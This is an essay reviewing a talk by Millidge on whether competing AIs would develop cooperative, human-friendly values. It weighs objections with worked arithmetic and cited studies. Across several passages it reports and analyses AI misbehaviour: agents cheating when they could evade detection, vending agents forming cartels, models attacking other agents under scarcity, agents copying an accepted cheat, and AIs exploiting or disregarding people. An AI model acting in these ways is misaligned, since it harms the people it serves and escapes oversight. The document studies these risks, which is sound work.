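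Suppose an agent could profitably cheat in 2% of its deals and would gain 5 units each time. Cheating only in those cases would add an average of 0.1 units per deal, so a rule against cheating is the better policy if identifying them uses up more than that. Cheaper computing would eventually remove this reason for the rule, but the risk of mistakes could preserve the rule for longer. If the agent loses 100 units when caught, and is caught in one of every 20 cases it judges safe, cheating earns an average of 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25 units each time. Following the rule is then better even if identifying the cases takes no resources. To do better without the rule, an AI would have to outguess other AIs that were trying to catch it.

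These conditions could hold among AIs and still fail between AIs and people. The table considers AIs that are far more capable than people.

| Condition | Among AIs | Between AIs and people |
|---|---|---|
| Similar power | Holds if no AI gets far ahead | Fails |
| Gains from trade | Likely | Shrink as AIs learn to do people's work |
| Need to deter cheating | Fades if AIs can read each other | Remains, but people may not notice the cheating |
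| Memory and reputation | Strong if identities are reliable | Weaker, because people would rely on AIs to keep the records |
| Communication | Very fast | As slow as speech and reading |
| Limited computation | Holds while AIs struggle to outguess each other | Weak, because people are easier to predict |

If the table is right, competition would favour values that govern how AIs treat each other, with little pressure to extend them to people.

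### Habits that last only while they pay

One commenter on the talk objected that the second step confuses two distinctions. One is between valuing friendship intrinsically and valuing it instrumentally. The other is whether an agent that values it instrumentally follows a rule it worked out long ago or works out the best action each time. Saving effort explains why an agent would keep using an old rule, but not why it would come to care about its friends.

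People easily drop rules they follow only because the rules are useful. The commenter, for example, had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years and switched soon after someone suggested a better one. An AI that cooperated out of habit could likewise stop once cooperation stopped being useful to it. Its partners would be slightly safer than those of an AI that recalculated whether to cooperate every time, but only until it thought of betraying them.

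The commenter thinks human friendship is more robust because evolution built the desire for it into people. Another participant added that this reverses Millidge's order of events, since people first want friendship and cooperation follows from that desire.

This is a strong objection to the claim that saving effort produces intrinsic values, but it is less clear how it applies to an AI's trained dispositions. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so a trained disposition towards honesty might be as hard for the model to discard as friendship is for a person. But developers can change that disposition in the next version, and an AI that designed its own successor could leave it out. The model that succeeded the cartel-forming vending agents lost their bad habits after a change in training, which could remove good habits just as quickly.

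### How similar the values would be

Millidge extends the argument about affection and anger to other human drives and values. Curiosity and play lead to useful discoveries, and ideas such as justice and liberalism let large numbers of people with different beliefs live and trade together. AIs facing the same problems might therefore reinvent these drives and values.

One reader replied that evolution could have solved these problems in many ways, and that another tool-using species might have social instincts as different from human ones as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. A second reader thought the disagreement was smaller than it looked, since the drives do stabilise cooperation and only their details could vary. But this reader doubted that an AI would need a recognisable version of any of them.

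Whether cooperation among AIs would produce a human value such as affection depends largely on how precisely we describe that value. At its simplest, affection could mean that an agent associates certain partners with good results, and almost any AI that deals with others would probably have something like that. But human affection also includes enjoying a friend's company, noticing the friend's moods and wanting the friend's life to go well, and these are most of what people treasure about it.

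Anyone who argues that AIs would develop a value because it is useful also has to show that nothing else would be more useful. One critic compared the talk's argument to a mistake that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attributed to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI rewarded for finding patterns that compress its data would pursue science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could earn far more reward by building a device that produced encrypted strings of zeros and then revealed the key. The data would look random until the key decrypted it to all zeros. Similarly, friendship may help an agent cooperate, but an AI that can copy itself or merge with a rival might have better options.

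People who face the same problem can settle on different rules. *In Search of Machine Normativity* cites a survey of more than 300 Indian villages where farm labourers paid landowners with a share of the crop. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings. Sharing the crop spreads the risk of a bad harvest, which helps explain why it is common, but this doesn't determine the size of the shares. Similarly, AI societies might all develop rules for dividing resources but differ enormously in how much those rules leave for people.

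### Who counts as a partner

The fourth step is the weakest, because values that people recognise are not always good for people. For example, loyalty to a group and willingness to fight outsiders on its behalf are familiar human values.

A commenter replied to Millidge that human evolution had produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that humans' treatment of other creatures is not encouraging. Liberalism has a similar history. Millidge credits it with helping some societies outcompete most others in the 18th and 19th centuries, but several of those societies denied the people they enslaved or colonized the rights that their own citizens had.

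Corporations also cooperate without concern for others. They have reputations and make agreements, which is useful to the people who deal with them. But one participant in the discussion said that a world containing only corporations would be dead. A society of AIs could also be orderly without anyone in it who enjoyed being there.

People could also be easy to exploit. They often keep cooperating even when cheating would benefit them, which works well as long as most others do the same. Another critic expects this habit to fail against selfish agents that adapt and copy themselves quickly, and thinks people would be dead before the most interesting cooperation among AIs began. From outside, the AIs might seem to act as one, much as a town's residents work together to remove a wild animal despite their disagreements.

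All these objections concern AIs that cooperate only because they benefit from it. A small amount of intrinsic concern for people could change the result. Suppose an AI can give up 1 unit to provide something worth 10 units to people, who can give back only 0.3. An AI that cares only about its own return loses 0.7 units and stops. An AI that gives human welfare a weight *w* will continue if 0.3 + 10*w* is greater than 1, so any weight above 0.07 is enough. This is far below the weight of two-thirds that made cooperation the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, because here people gain ten times what the AI gives up.

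Competition would still work against this concern, but perhaps slowly. If each AI has an income of 1,000 units per cycle and grows in proportion to what it keeps, the caring type is at a disadvantage of only 0.07% per cycle. A selfish type that started with 1% of the population would need about 6,600 cycles to reach half, or 18 years at one cycle a day. The disadvantage would grow if people's needs took up more of the AIs' income, for example because AIs wanted the land where people grew food.

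### Values inherited from human text

AIs can learn some of this concern from the human writing developers train them on. Millidge thinks this makes alignment easier, because people learn abstract values such as duty and charity largely from their culture, and language models learn from a written record of that culture. Developers would have to work out how the brain produces people's innate drives before they could give those drives to an AI. A commenter agreed that today's language models are much easier to make generally nice than AIs built more like brains would be.

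AIs would have a reason to keep shared values that arise from competition, because those values benefit the AIs that hold them, but the values may not include people. Shared values that AIs inherit from text written by people would include people from the start, though they may not last in a society of AIs.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* defines an agent's stake as anything whose loss or danger changes how the agent behaves. Some stakes come from the prompt, such as an instruction to win as many points as possible. Others, which the paper calls "emulated stakes", come from training. A model has no family or neighbours whose approval it needs, but it may act as if approval mattered because it learned from the writing of people who cared about approval.

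Some evidence suggests that models have such stakes. The paper cites a 2026 study by Bito and others in which models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer, after hearing others argue for the opposite side. Five of the six models conformed more when acceptance by the group seemed to matter, for instance because the vote was public or because they would keep working with the same colleagues, even though nobody had offered them a reward for fitting in.

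Later training can change these tendencies. In an earlier experiment by Zhu and others, models often gave up a correct answer when several simulated participants agreed on a wrong one. Training to follow instructions sharply reduced this conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Mistral and Qwen2 models had conformed little to begin with and changed only slightly.

The tendencies that models inherit do not always favour people. Laurito and others (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of product descriptions, research abstracts or film summaries, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the machine-written version more often than human judges did. This may simply reflect a preference for a familiar style, but a seller who wrote their own description would still lose the sale.

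In another study, Masumori and Ikegami put agents in a simulated world and told them they would die if their energy ran out. When a task meant crossing a deadly zone, GPT-4o and several other models completed it only 33% of the time. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked other agents, at rates reaching more than 80%. Starving people may also fight over food, so this behaviour is recognisably human, but people would not want it from an AI that was competing with them for resources.

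Other people also constantly reinforce a person's values. Someone who breaks promises soon hears about it from friends and colleagues. A model that inherits the habit of keeping promises doesn't have these friends and colleagues, so in a society of AIs, other AIs would have to reinforce the habit. If AIs punished each other for cheating other AIs but not for cheating people, only the original training would sustain their inherited habit of treating people fairly.

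Researchers could test this with methods the paper proposes. They could set up a group of agents that serve human clients and can punish each other for mistreating clients, and then remove the power to punish. If the agents began to mistreat clients, their good conduct had depended on enforcement. If the agents still treated clients well, the researchers could compare versions of the model from before and after its later training to find where that disposition came from. They would need to measure what the agents did, since an agent may apologise and promise to improve without changing its behaviour.

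The inherited route also depends on how developers build future systems. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that AIs that choose their actions through search and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) would tend to be ruthless. Byrnes excludes today's language models because they still learn mostly by imitation. If reward came to shape models more than imitation did, they might keep their knowledge of human values but lose the tendency to act on them.

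### Using mammalian values as a starting point

Sarma and Hay propose starting AI systems off with the values that mammals share, which could help an AI interpret what it observes. Suppose it sees someone spend every evening alone, and people who prefer solitude are twice as likely to do this as people who want company. An AI that began by treating the two preferences as equally likely would now put the chance that the person wants company at one in three. An AI that began 90% sure that people, like other social mammals, want company would still put it at 82%, and might suggest calling a friend. This would be good advice for someone lonely but bad advice for someone who prefers solitude, so the starting assumptions should be weak enough for evidence to overturn.

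The proposal helps much less in deciding whose values the AI should serve. A cat and a mouse both have systems for seeking food and for fear, but the cat can eat only if the mouse dies. Their shared values do not settle the conflict. Giving every mammal equal weight would give rats and mice far more total weight than people, and giving each person more weight is a moral decision that cannot be derived from brain research. The same is true of favouring CARE over RAGE, since mammals have both. Knowledge of mammals could therefore make an AI better at understanding people without making it any more willing to help them.

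### Making most AIs well aligned

One of Millidge's preliminary suggestions for a world with many AIs is to align as many of them as possible. Somebody may still build an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, but all the others would have a strong reason to unite against it.

How much safety this provides depends on how independent the AIs are. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If 100 AIs run on 100 unrelated models, the chance that most of them are misaligned is practically zero. If 20 run on each of five unrelated models, it is 0.9%. If all 100 run on one model, it is 10%. Developers train on much of the same text and borrow each other's methods, so the real risk with five models would be higher than 0.9%.

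An aligned majority also has to notice the threat and act on it. Agents in teams often left safety problems to others, and in Vaid's experiments most agents copied a cheat that the system had accepted. The majority could therefore shrink as agents copy one another, even if every model passed when tested alone. Numbers also matter less than resources, because ten misaligned AIs that controlled most of the world's chips could defeat 90 aligned ones.

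### Relying on overlapping values

Millidge also suggests that AIs do not all need the same values, as long as their values overlap in ways that are good for people. This is more realistic than requiring perfect agreement, because developers and users disagree about what an AI should value.

However, the AIs may have less in common than it seems. Suppose people need ten things, and each of ten AIs protects nine of them. If each AI neglects a different need, no need is protected by all ten. But nine AIs protect each need, so people would be well protected if the AIs decided by majority vote.

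The rules for making decisions can also change the outcome when the AIs' values stay the same. Suppose five AIs each have an independent 80% chance of rejecting a harmful plan. If all five have to approve the plan, it goes ahead in about one case in 3,000. If any one of them can carry it out alone, it goes ahead in 67% of cases. But requiring everyone's approval also blocks good plans. If each AI wrongly rejects 10% of them, only 59% go ahead.

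AIs are also most likely to share values that help them deal with each other, such as keeping agreements and respecting property. AIs from every developer might agree on these but disagree about what they owe to people who have nothing to trade.

### Keeping people useful and represented

Millidge's last suggestion is to bring people into AI society through devices that connect brains to computers. People could then exchange thoughts with AIs directly instead of through slow speech. This is possible in principle if brains and AI models represent the world in somewhat similar ways, as Millidge believes.

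Faster communication would improve only one of the six conditions. A person with a perfect connection would still think at the speed of a human brain and might still have little to offer in trade. The connection could also let AIs read and influence people's thoughts, which would make people easier to exploit.

People could be represented even if they weren't useful. Shareholders can vote without doing any of a company's work, and the law protects children who earn nothing. People could likewise hold votes or vetoes in the institutions through which AIs settle disputes and change their rules. One commenter pointed out that people today benefit from belonging to many overlapping groups, and thought that a strict hierarchy would serve them badly. Someone who loses a vote in one group may have allies in another. But these rights would last only as long as the AIs responsible for enforcing them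 were willing to do so.

Millidge asks whether minds of very different kinds could agree on fair rules, and mentions the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose society's rules without knowing what position they will hold. Someone who might turn out to be poor has a reason to protect the poor. An AI behind the veil would have a similar reason to protect people only if it had to imagine that it might turn out to be a person. The designers of the exercise have to decide whether it does, so the veil cannot by itself ensure that the rules take people into account.

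People could also keep control over which AIs get copied. Dogs are friendlier to people than wolves, largely because people controlled which dogs were fed, sheltered and bred. Customers and developers now have a similar influence over AI agents, and while they keep it, treating people well can help an agent compete. Agents that hire other agents would weaken that influence, because the hiring agents would select for whatever served them best.
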